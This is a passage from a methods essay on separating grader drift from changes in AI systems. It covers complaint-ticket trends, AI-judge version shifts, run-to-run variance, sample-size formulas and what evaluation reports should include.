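| 5 May to 31 August | −8.0% (t = −1.77) | −3.8% (t = −0.93) |
| 1 June to 31 August | −18.1% (t = −2.85) | −14.1% (t = −2.68) |

Here t is the estimated trend divided by its standard error, and values between about −2 and 2 are compatible with no trend. The top row shows the headline fall of 10 per cent a month, which depends partly on data from September, after the reviewers' last batch. If the data stop at the end of August, which is closer to the period the reviewers scored, the fall per interview could easily be chance. The steep fall from June to August is exaggerated because it starts near a peak in the ratio of interview tickets to technical ones.

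The tickets also don't match the timing of the improvement. Tickets per interview rose in June and July, just after the index made its largest jump. The records weakly suggest that the agent was better by September than in May, but they don't support a sudden improvement in late May. The firm had no consistent ticket counts before May, so the records can't be used to check for earlier changes.

Fewer tickets doesn't necessarily mean fewer failures either. Most people who have a bad interview may never complain, and the number who do can depend on who applies. Zhang and Esposito suggest that applicants without a colleague at the firm may complain more readily, which would have made the true improvement larger than the drop in tickets.

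Matching tickets to individual scores would be a more direct check, but the scored recordings had no candidate identifiers. Also, only about 10 to 25 of the 2,611 scored interviews would have had a ticket, since 46 tickets a day across tens of thousands of interviews a week is at most about one ticket per 100 interviews. A firm could instead take recordings of interviews that led to complaints and add them, unmarked, to each batch. If reviewers found the faults that candidates had reported in 80 per cent of these recordings in May but only 60 per cent in August, and the faults were equally obvious, the reviewers would probably have become more lenient or less attentive.

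### Whether an automated judge can stay the same

Many developers now use an AI model to score outputs. Such a judge doesn't get tired or compare notes with a colleague, but it provides the constant standard that A and B can't guarantee only if it gives the same output roughly the same score twice in a row, and again months later.

Scores from two identical runs often differ. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Haldar and Hockenmaier had three models judge the same material three times with the same instructions and settings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the models agreed with themselves at 0.33 to 0.79 when judging the accuracy of summaries and 0.27 to 0.56 when comparing chatbot conversations. Removing the random element from a judge's answers made them repeatable but slightly less accurate than a majority vote of three ordinary runs.

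Fixing a model's version and turning off deliberate randomness doesn't guarantee identical results when the model runs on a provider's servers. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each under these conditions. The share of verdicts that changed between runs ranged from 0.13 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7 per cent for the least steady judge. For the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, these changes largely averaged out, and the same models came top in every run. For two noisier judges, the top three or five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs. This is ordinary grader noise, and averaging over more items or more runs reduces it.

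A new version of the judge causes a bigger problem. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had successive versions of Claude Opus review the same small set of submissions to a machine-learning conference, with the same instructions each time.

| Judge | Share of papers rated acceptable |
| --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 82% |
| Opus 4.7 | 46% |
| Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Opus 5 | 17% |
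| Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 12% |
| Human reviewers | 31% |

In a larger random sample of 183 papers, the share fell by 52 percentage points between the oldest and newest of these versions. Rerunning either version on the small set moved only one paper across the threshold. A firm that switched reviewers from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 halfway through the summer would have seen its product's scores drop sharply, even if the product had not changed.

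The newer version raised more criticisms, rather than only judging the same faults more harshly. Guo removed the scores from each version's written criticisms and had both versions rate the remaining text. The later criticisms alone lowered the share of acceptable papers by 35 percentage points. After both sets were rewritten to remove evaluative wording, the later criticisms listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, against 12 in the earlier ones. Another model found that the papers' text supported most of the weaknesses in both lists (83 and 87 per cent). Some of the change therefore resembles closer reading, which a human reviewer might also develop over time.

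Newer judges are not always stricter. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) examined five version changes in essay grading and found that the average score moved by between −133 and +125 points on a 1,000-point scale. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) found that a new version of Qwen was more lenient than the old one. A new version of Mistral gave 93 per cent of research proposals the same score. Correcting its average could not restore the lost differences between good and bad proposals, so a developer would have to reject that judge or change how it is used.

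Developers could keep using the old version of a judge, but the provider may not allow it. One of Sunkavalli's 12 judges became unavailable partway through the study. Developers can save an open-weight model and run it for years, but even an unchanging judge can mismeasure progress. On two of Sunkavalli's four sets of English essays, the judges were harsher on good essays than on weak ones, relative to human graders. A fixed judge with that bias would underestimate the agent's improvement. On another set, the pattern was reversed.

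An automated judge therefore needs saved items of its own. Sunkavalli found that rescoring 20 saved essays with both versions would usually detect four of the five changes, while the smallest, of 19 points, needed about 100 essays. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a continuous version of this check. The current judge regularly rescores an anchor set that people have already labelled, and a shift in its scores relative to the human labels suggests that the judge has changed. The method detected a real change of judge in all 60 trial runs. Li also shows why a team shouldn't follow the common practice of running an ordinary significance test after every new score. Each test adds another chance of a false alarm, and the practice raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of the runs in which nothing had changed.

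The best way for micro1 to use an automated judge would be to have one version score all the saved recordings from March to August within a few days, in random order and without dates. Neither drift in the reviewers nor a later update to the judge could then affect the trend. If its scores also rose by about half a standard deviation, shared leniency would be a much less likely explanation for the reviewers' result.

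If the judge found no rise, the reviewers might have drifted, or the judge might have missed what improved. These studies tested judges on text, but an interview also depends on timing, sound and picture. The firm could test the judge on copies of good recordings with a longer pause before each reply, or with the sound half a second out of sync with the picture. If the judge gives those copies the same scores as the originals, its scores can't be used to tell whether the agent improved.

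## Separating the graders from a system that answers differently each time

A recorded interview stays the same however often reviewers score it, but a chatbot usually writes a new answer when it gets the same question again. Some evaluators have graded the new answer and compared its score with the old one. In an early example from medicine, *Accuracy and Reliability of Chatbot Responses to Physician Questions* (Goodman, Patrinely and colleagues, 2023) had 33 physicians write questions about their own specialties and grade ChatGPT's answers from 1 (completely incorrect) to 6 (completely correct).

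The 180 answers averaged 4.4, but 36 of them scored 2 or lower. Between 8 and 17 days later, the researchers asked ChatGPT those questions again, and the physicians graded new answers to 34 of them. The average for these questions rose from 1.6 to 3.9. Twenty-six scores went up, seven stayed the same and one went down. In one case, ChatGPT had recommended at least a year of two anti-clotting drugs after a certain type of stroke, and got a 1. Eleven days later it recommended at least 90 days and got a 6.

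Goodman and colleagues describe this as a significant improvement over a short period, and suggest that updates to ChatGPT and feedback from its users could explain it. But at least four things could have raised the scores:

| Possible cause | Why scores would rise | What would have tested it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An update | The new version answers better | Grading old and new answers together |
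| Luck | An unchanged chatbot writes a better answer on some runs | Asking each question several times on one day |
| The choice of bad answers | Low scores include unlucky answers and harsh grades, which tend to recover | Asking all 180 questions again |
| Grader drift | The physicians became more lenient | Grading the saved answers again |

Picking questions for their low scores causes regression to the mean, as it does with exam answers. The scale adds to the effect, since an answer that scored 1 can't score lower.

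The size of this effect depends on r, the correlation between the scores of two separate answers to the same question. If only chance were at work, the second average would be roughly:

4.4 − r × (4.4 − 1.6)

If r is 0.5, this gives 3.0, so chance would account for 1.4 of the 2.3 points. If r is about 0.18, chance would account for the whole rise. Nobody measured r, and the formula is crude for scores that bunch at one end of a scale, but selection could easily have produced more than half of the gain.

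A second comparison in the same study avoids the selection. Two physicians graded answers to 44 questions about melanoma and immunotherapy, and 90 days later they graded new answers to all 44 from a newer version of the chatbot. The average grade rose from 5.2 to 5.7. The newer version may well have answered better, but the two physicians were the study's senior authors and probably knew which version they were grading, so the increase also includes any drift in their standards and any effect of expecting a better model. They could have measured both by grading some of the old answers again in the same round, without labels.

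### Why good graders can look unreliable

Suppose that an unchanged chatbot answers many prompts, and that graders with steady standards score the answers out of ten. The scores then vary for three reasons:

| Source of variation | Variance |
| --- | --- |
| Some prompts get better answers than others on average | 1.00 |
| Two runs on the same prompt differ in quality | 0.64 |
| A grader gives the same answer different scores | 0.36 |

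The total is 2.00. The correlation between two scores is the share of this total that the two have in common. Two scores of one saved answer have both the prompt and the run in common:

(1.00 + 0.64) / 2.00 = 0.82

Two scores of separately generated answers have only the prompt in common:

1.00 / 2.00 = 0.50

The graders are equally careful in both cases. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) applies the usual labels to AI systems, under which reliability of 0.75 or more is good and anything below 0.50 is poor. A developer who measured these graders on regenerated answers would find them borderline poor, and might pay to retrain people who are doing well when most of the inconsistency comes from the chatbot.

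Run-to-run variation and grader noise both reduce agreement on regenerated answers, so high agreement is easier to interpret than low agreement. *ChatGPT Responses in Hard Flaccid Syndrome* put 16 questions about a men's health condition to ChatGPT twice, four days apart. The accuracy ratings matched for 14 of the questions, which suggests the chatbot and the raters were both fairly consistent. With only 16 questions, though, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 62 to 98 per cent, and raters may have remembered their earlier ratings.

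### How many answers it takes to detect drift

An evaluator can work out the number of repeats in advance. If d is the drift to detect and V is the variance of the difference between an item's two scores, the number needed is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, so it would detect a drift of size d in 80 studies out of 100. For a saved answer, only grader noise differs between the two scores, so V is 2 × 0.36 = 0.72. A regenerated answer also varies from run to run, so V is 2 × (0.64 + 0.36) = 2.00. If June's prompts are also new, V is 4.00.

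| What graders score in June | Number needed to detect a drift of 0.3 |
| --- | --- |
| March's saved answers | 63 |
| New answers to March's prompts | 175 |
| New answers to new prompts | 349 |

These figures assume that the same grader scores each repeated item both times, and that all graders drift by the same amount.

The larger samples help only if the model has not changed. Ten thousand new answers to March's prompts would let us estimate the total change in scores to within about 0.03 points, but we would be no more certain how much of that change came from the graders and how much from the model.

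### How much real systems vary between runs

Three recent studies show whether a run-to-run variance of 0.64 is realistic. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models solve 99 programming problems five times under each of two sets of instructions, and a website's automated tests marked the programs. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, wording the request in ten ways and collecting 100 responses to each wording from each model. Mustahsan and colleagues gave AI agents up to 64 attempts at each question in FRAMES, a benchmark that requires facts from several documents, and GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tools such as web search.

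The middle column below shows the share of one model's variation that comes from rerunning it rather than from the prompt. For Haase and colleagues' two measures, this share excludes differences between models. The last column shows how many regenerated answers an evaluator would need to detect a drift of 0.3 if the prompt variance stays at 1.00 and the grader noise at 0.36.

| Task | Share from rerunning | Regenerated answers needed |
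| --- | --- | --- |
| Originality of ideas (Haase and colleagues) | 18% | about 100 |
| Programming problems, median model (Zhou and colleagues) | 26% | about 120 |
| FRAMES (Mustahsan and colleagues) | 29–50% | about 130–240 |
| The example above | 39% | 175 |
| GAIA (Mustahsan and colleagues) | 23–70% | about 110–460 |
| Number of ideas (Haase and colleagues) | 69% | about 450 |

Every row has 63 saved answers. The example's 39 per cent is moderate, but the range is too wide for an evaluator to borrow a figure from another task. Mustahsan and colleagues also used an AI judge to mark the answers behind these figures, so some of the variation they attribute to the agent may come from the judge's inconsistency.

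A pilot can supply the missing values. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per problem were enough to estimate how much of the variation comes from rerunning the system. If people do the grading, they also need to score some of the pilot's answers twice, or the evaluator can't tell the graders' noise from the system's.

### One blind session for old and new answers

A full design combines several runs per prompt, saved answers from both periods and some double scoring. It could work like this:

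1. In March, the evaluator runs the model twice on each of 100 prompts and saves all 200 answers. Graders score each answer once.
2. In June, the evaluator runs the current version twice on the same prompts and saves another 200 answers.
3. Graders then score all 400 answers in a random order without knowing their source, and see 40 of them a second time. One grader scores every answer to a given prompt, in both months, with plenty of other items in between.

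With the variances above, the results might be as follows. The margins are 95 per cent intervals.

| What the evaluator wants to know | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drift | March's answers: June score minus March score | 6.3 − 6.0 = 0.3 ± 0.12 |
| Model change | June's answers minus March's answers, using June scores for both | 6.4 − 6.3 = 0.1 ± 0.20 |
| Grader noise | Half the average squared difference between two June scores of one answer | 0.72 / 2 = 0.36 |
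| Run-to-run variation | Half the average squared difference between two runs of one version on one prompt, minus grader noise | 2.00 / 2 − 0.36 = 0.64 |

The estimate of model change doesn't use March's scores, so a developer who only wants to know whether the new version is better can have graders score both versions' answers in one session. If nobody saved the old version's answers but that version is still available, the developer can generate more answers from it. The developer can't use those answers to measure drift, because no grader scored them in March.

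The graders clearly gave March's answers higher scores in June, but the change in the model is less certain. It may have improved by as much as 0.3 points or become slightly worse. Detecting an improvement of 0.1 points with 80 per cent power would take about 785 prompts with two runs per version, and more if the update helps on some prompts and hurts on others.

Having the same grader score every run of a prompt prevents differences in severity from inflating the run-to-run variation. If a harsh grader scored one run and a lenient grader scored the other, the gap between their scores would look like inconsistency in the model. The mixed session has a drawback too, since better new answers may lower the scores of the old ones, as happened with synthetic voices.

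The two runs in each month should take place on different days. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for checking which brands chatbots recommend, warns that changes in a model's version or behaviour over time can look like noise in a snapshot. If the second day's answers consistently score higher than the first day's in a blind session, the provider may have updated the model without notice. An evaluator who collected both runs within a minute would miss this change.

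Repeated requests must also produce new answers. Anand (*Ask Which, Not How Good*, 2026) asked AI judges to score the same material three times, but an intermediary service had stored the first responses and returned identical copies for 99.8 per cent of the repeats. The judges seemed consistent until Anand noticed that the responses' identification codes matched. A chatbot behind the same kind of service would seem to give the same answer every time.

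### When to add runs, prompts or graders

Two studies seem to support opposite advice about repeated runs. Zhou and colleagues calculate that unlimited reruns would narrow the margin of error around a typical model's score by only 14 per cent, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, finds that averaging several runs can make a comparison between models several times more sensitive. On 164 programming problems, averaging reduced the smallest statistically significant difference between two typical models from 8 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

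Zhou and colleagues estimate how well a model would do on new problems, which depends heavily on how difficult those problems are. Wang compares two models on the same problems, so much of the effect of difficulty cancels out, and most of the remaining noise comes from random variation between runs. Comparing March's model with June's on the same prompts is like Wang's case, so repeated runs are worthwhile.

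When people do the grading, their time usually costs far more than another run. An evaluator who can afford two scores per prompt must therefore choose between scoring the same answer twice and scoring answers from two runs. With the example's variances, a single score differs from the prompt's true average with a variance of 1.00. Averaging two scores of the same answer reduces this only to 0.82, because both scores include the same chance variation in that answer. Averaging scores from two runs reduces it to 0.50. Measuring the graders still requires scoring some answers twice, but a modest share of the answers is enough.

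Neither more runs nor more prompts can make up for having too few graders. Suppose that individual graders' standards drift by different amounts, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If G graders rescore n saved answers between them, the standard error of the average drift is:

√(0.3² / G + 0.72 / n)

The first term doesn't contain n, so more answers can't reduce it.

| Graders | Saved answers rescored | Standard error of the drift |
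| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 63 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 630 | 0.18 |
| 3 | Unlimited | 0.17 |
| 10 | 63 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 630 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 63 | 0.12 |

Thirty graders who rescore about two answers each give a better estimate than three graders who rescore 210 each. With three graders, even a drift of 0.3 points would not be statistically significant.

This limit applies when the three graders represent a larger group, for example when three members of a team of 30 do all the rescoring. If the same three people scored everything in both months, the evaluator only has to correct for their drift, and rescoring more saved answers does improve the estimate of that drift. The correction doesn't show how other graders would have changed.

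Anand derives a similar limit for AI judges. A judge may favor one system's style, and asking more questions doesn't remove that preference from its scores. With one judge from six current models, reliability on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, could not exceed 0.798 even with unlimited questions. When the judges instead chose the better of two answers, the limit rose to 0.986, although a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

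Ignoring such differences makes results look too certain. In the example, an evaluator who treated 630 repeats from three graders as independent would report a standard error of about 0.04 when the correct figure is 0.18. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that standard errors in two applications with AI judges were 53 to 70 per cent too small when they ignored the choice of judge and the wording of instructions. Adding items made the problem worse, because the reported margin of error shrank while the ignored variation stayed the same.

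The same happens with people. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) ran simulations with real ratings of offensive comments, in which the same people had rated batches of 20. Once the simulations accounted for this, telling a good model from a slightly worse one took 2,500 ratings instead of 500 on four of the eight measures. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) concluded from similar simulations that evaluators often need more than ten raters per item to capture the range of opinion, rather than the usual one to five. They studied subjective questions, such as whether a comment is toxic, so factual questions may need fewer raters.

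### Blank controls when outputs vary

A saved output known to be faultless can be reused as a blank. But a prompt that has always produced a faultless answer may not do so next time, so the evaluator has to check each new output before using it as a blank. In *Performance of ChatGPT-4 as an Auxiliary Tool*, ChatGPT answered 30 questions about dental X-rays 30 times each, and experts graded all 900 answers. It answered seven questions correctly every time and four incorrectly every time, but 15 of the 30 got different grades on different runs.

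A few good answers are weak evidence that a prompt is safe to use for blanks. If a chatbot gets a question right on 90 per cent of runs, it will get it right three times in a row about 73 per cent of the time. If an evaluator generates 30 answers to use as blanks, from prompts that produce a clean answer on 95 per cent of runs, there is a 79 per cent chance that at least one contains a real fault. A grader who reports that fault will be correct, but the evaluator will record a false alarm.

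Pairs that graders should call a tie must show the same saved answer on both sides. Two runs of the same model may differ in quality, so a grader who prefers one may have a good reason.

When an evaluator enters an unchanged model twice under different codes, the two averages will differ by chance even if the graders' standards are steady. With 100 prompts and the example's variances, the gap will usually be at most 0.17 points if both codes carry the same saved answers, or 0.28 points if the model writes new answers for the second code. A gap of 0.2 points would therefore be a warning sign of scorer drift only if the answers were the same.

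For 12 of the systems under test, Anand generated two further sets of answers with identical settings and compared them, so the true difference between a system's two sets was zero. Several such comparisons are much more informative than one, because they show how often the evaluation reports a difference that doesn't exist. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, about one in 20 of them should appear significant.

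Batches of answers from the same system sometimes differ by more than chance variation between individual answers can explain. In *Evaluation and comparison of large language model responses to patient questions*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked two chatbots the same 15 questions about a viral infection three times. Five gynaecologists scored the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them. DeepSeek-V3's three sets averaged 21.6, 19.4 and 21.1 out of 25. Judging by the spread of the published scores, the gap between the best and worst sets is more than three times its standard error.

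Something may therefore have affected a whole set at once. The chatbots could search the web, and the researchers collected the answers over two weeks. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check whether the models changed during that time. If the experts scored the sets separately, they may also have scored one more harshly. Rescoring some answers from each set in a random order would help show whether the scoring was harsher or the answers were worse.

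### Agents that take many steps

Run-to-run variation can be much larger for an AI agent, which uses software tools over many steps, because an early choice affects everything that follows. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, the model Qwen scored 0.80 out of 1 on one attempt at an expense claim task and 0.10 on another.

Suppose graders give such an agent an 8 when it finishes a task and a 1 when it fails, and it finishes in half of its runs. The run-to-run variance is then 12.25 instead of 0.64. If the graders are as consistent as before, an evaluator would need about 2,200 new attempts to detect a drift of 0.3 points, even if the agent hasn't changed. Regrading 63 saved transcripts would still be enough.

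As with AI judges, turning off deliberate randomness doesn't stop a system from answering differently each time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents ten times on each of 500 software problems, with 12 combinations of model, tools and randomness setting. The success rate varied between full runs by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. With randomness set to zero, one agent's success rate still ranged from 19.8 to 25.2 per cent. Two attempts at the same problem often diverged within the first few per cent of the text and went on to different solutions.

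An average can also hide how unreliable an agent is. One of the agents solved 34.4 per cent of the problems on a typical attempt and 52.9 per cent at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5 per cent on all five. A user who gets one attempt needs the first figure, and a company that wants the same task done correctly every day needs the last.

Because of this variation, detecting a gain of 2 percentage points takes about nine full runs, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 36, according to figures cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026). The increase follows from the formula for drift, in which halving the difference to be detected quadruples the sample. People can't grade thousands of long transcripts that often, so an evaluator may be unable to detect a small improvement in an agent but can still measure the graders' drift with a modest number of saved transcripts.

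The developer has to save more than the agent's own words for those transcripts to be useful. Bjarnason and colleagues define an agent's full record as the initial instructions, everything the model writes, including its requests to tools, and every response from the tools, in order. Suppose an agent reports that it has paid an invoice, but the bank's response shows that the payment failed. March's graders saw that response and gave the agent a 2. If the developer saved only the agent's messages, June's graders may give it an 8, and the evaluator will conclude that the graders have become more generous.

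Tools also add variation unrelated to the model. Mustahsan and colleagues list several sources, including slow or unstable web services, request limits, and rules about when to retry or give up. They counted any attempt that took longer than two minutes as wrong. If a search service was slow on the day of June's runs, many attempts could fail together, and running the agent more often that day wouldn't average this out. Spreading the runs over several days helps. Graders can also use the saved tool responses to tell whether the agent made a mistake or the service failed.

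### What to report

Few published evaluations give readers enough information to separate variation in the grading from variation in the system's answers. Anand had two AI models examine 628 research papers and found that only 20 per cent stated whether the evaluation was run more than once. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots*, a study of health advice, is unusually clear about this. The researchers submitted each prompt once and describe the result as a snapshot that doesn't represent the range of possible answers. The raters agreed closely, at about 0.88, but this doesn't show whether a second set of answers would have earned the same scores.

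McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, offer a checklist for reports on whether AI models have dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. It asks developers to describe the human graders, how they worked and how well they agreed, and to state the exact model version, the number of runs and the uncertainty of the results. The checklist has no entry for changes in the graders' standards. A report that compares scores over several months should therefore add:

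- the dates of all runs and grading sessions, and which graders took part in each
- the number of prompts, runs per prompt and saved outputs that graders scored again, and how the evaluator chose them
- whether graders knew the source of an output or could recognise the repeats
- the average drift with its margin of error, and each grader's own drift
- run-to-run variation and grader noise, as separate figures
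- the number of blanks and the errors on them
- the trend both before and after correcting for drift

The evaluator should report run-to-run variation and grader noise in points on the scale, not only as a correlation. *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026) points out that the intraclass correlation becomes unreliable when an agent scores near the top of the scale on almost everything, and instead uses the average standard deviation between repeated runs of the same case. In Goodman and colleagues' study, agreement between the two physicians fell from 0.7 to 0.4 when they graded the newer chatbot. The physicians may have become less consistent, but nearly all the newer answers scored close to the maximum, which alone would lower the figure.

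For the example with 100 prompts, a short report could read: "Five graders rescored 200 answers from March without knowing their date, and gave them 0.3 points more than before (95 per cent interval 0.18 to 0.42). In the same session, June's answers scored 0.1 points higher than March's (−0.10 to 0.30). The standard deviation was 0.8 points between runs on the same prompt and 0.6 points between one grader's scores for the same answer."
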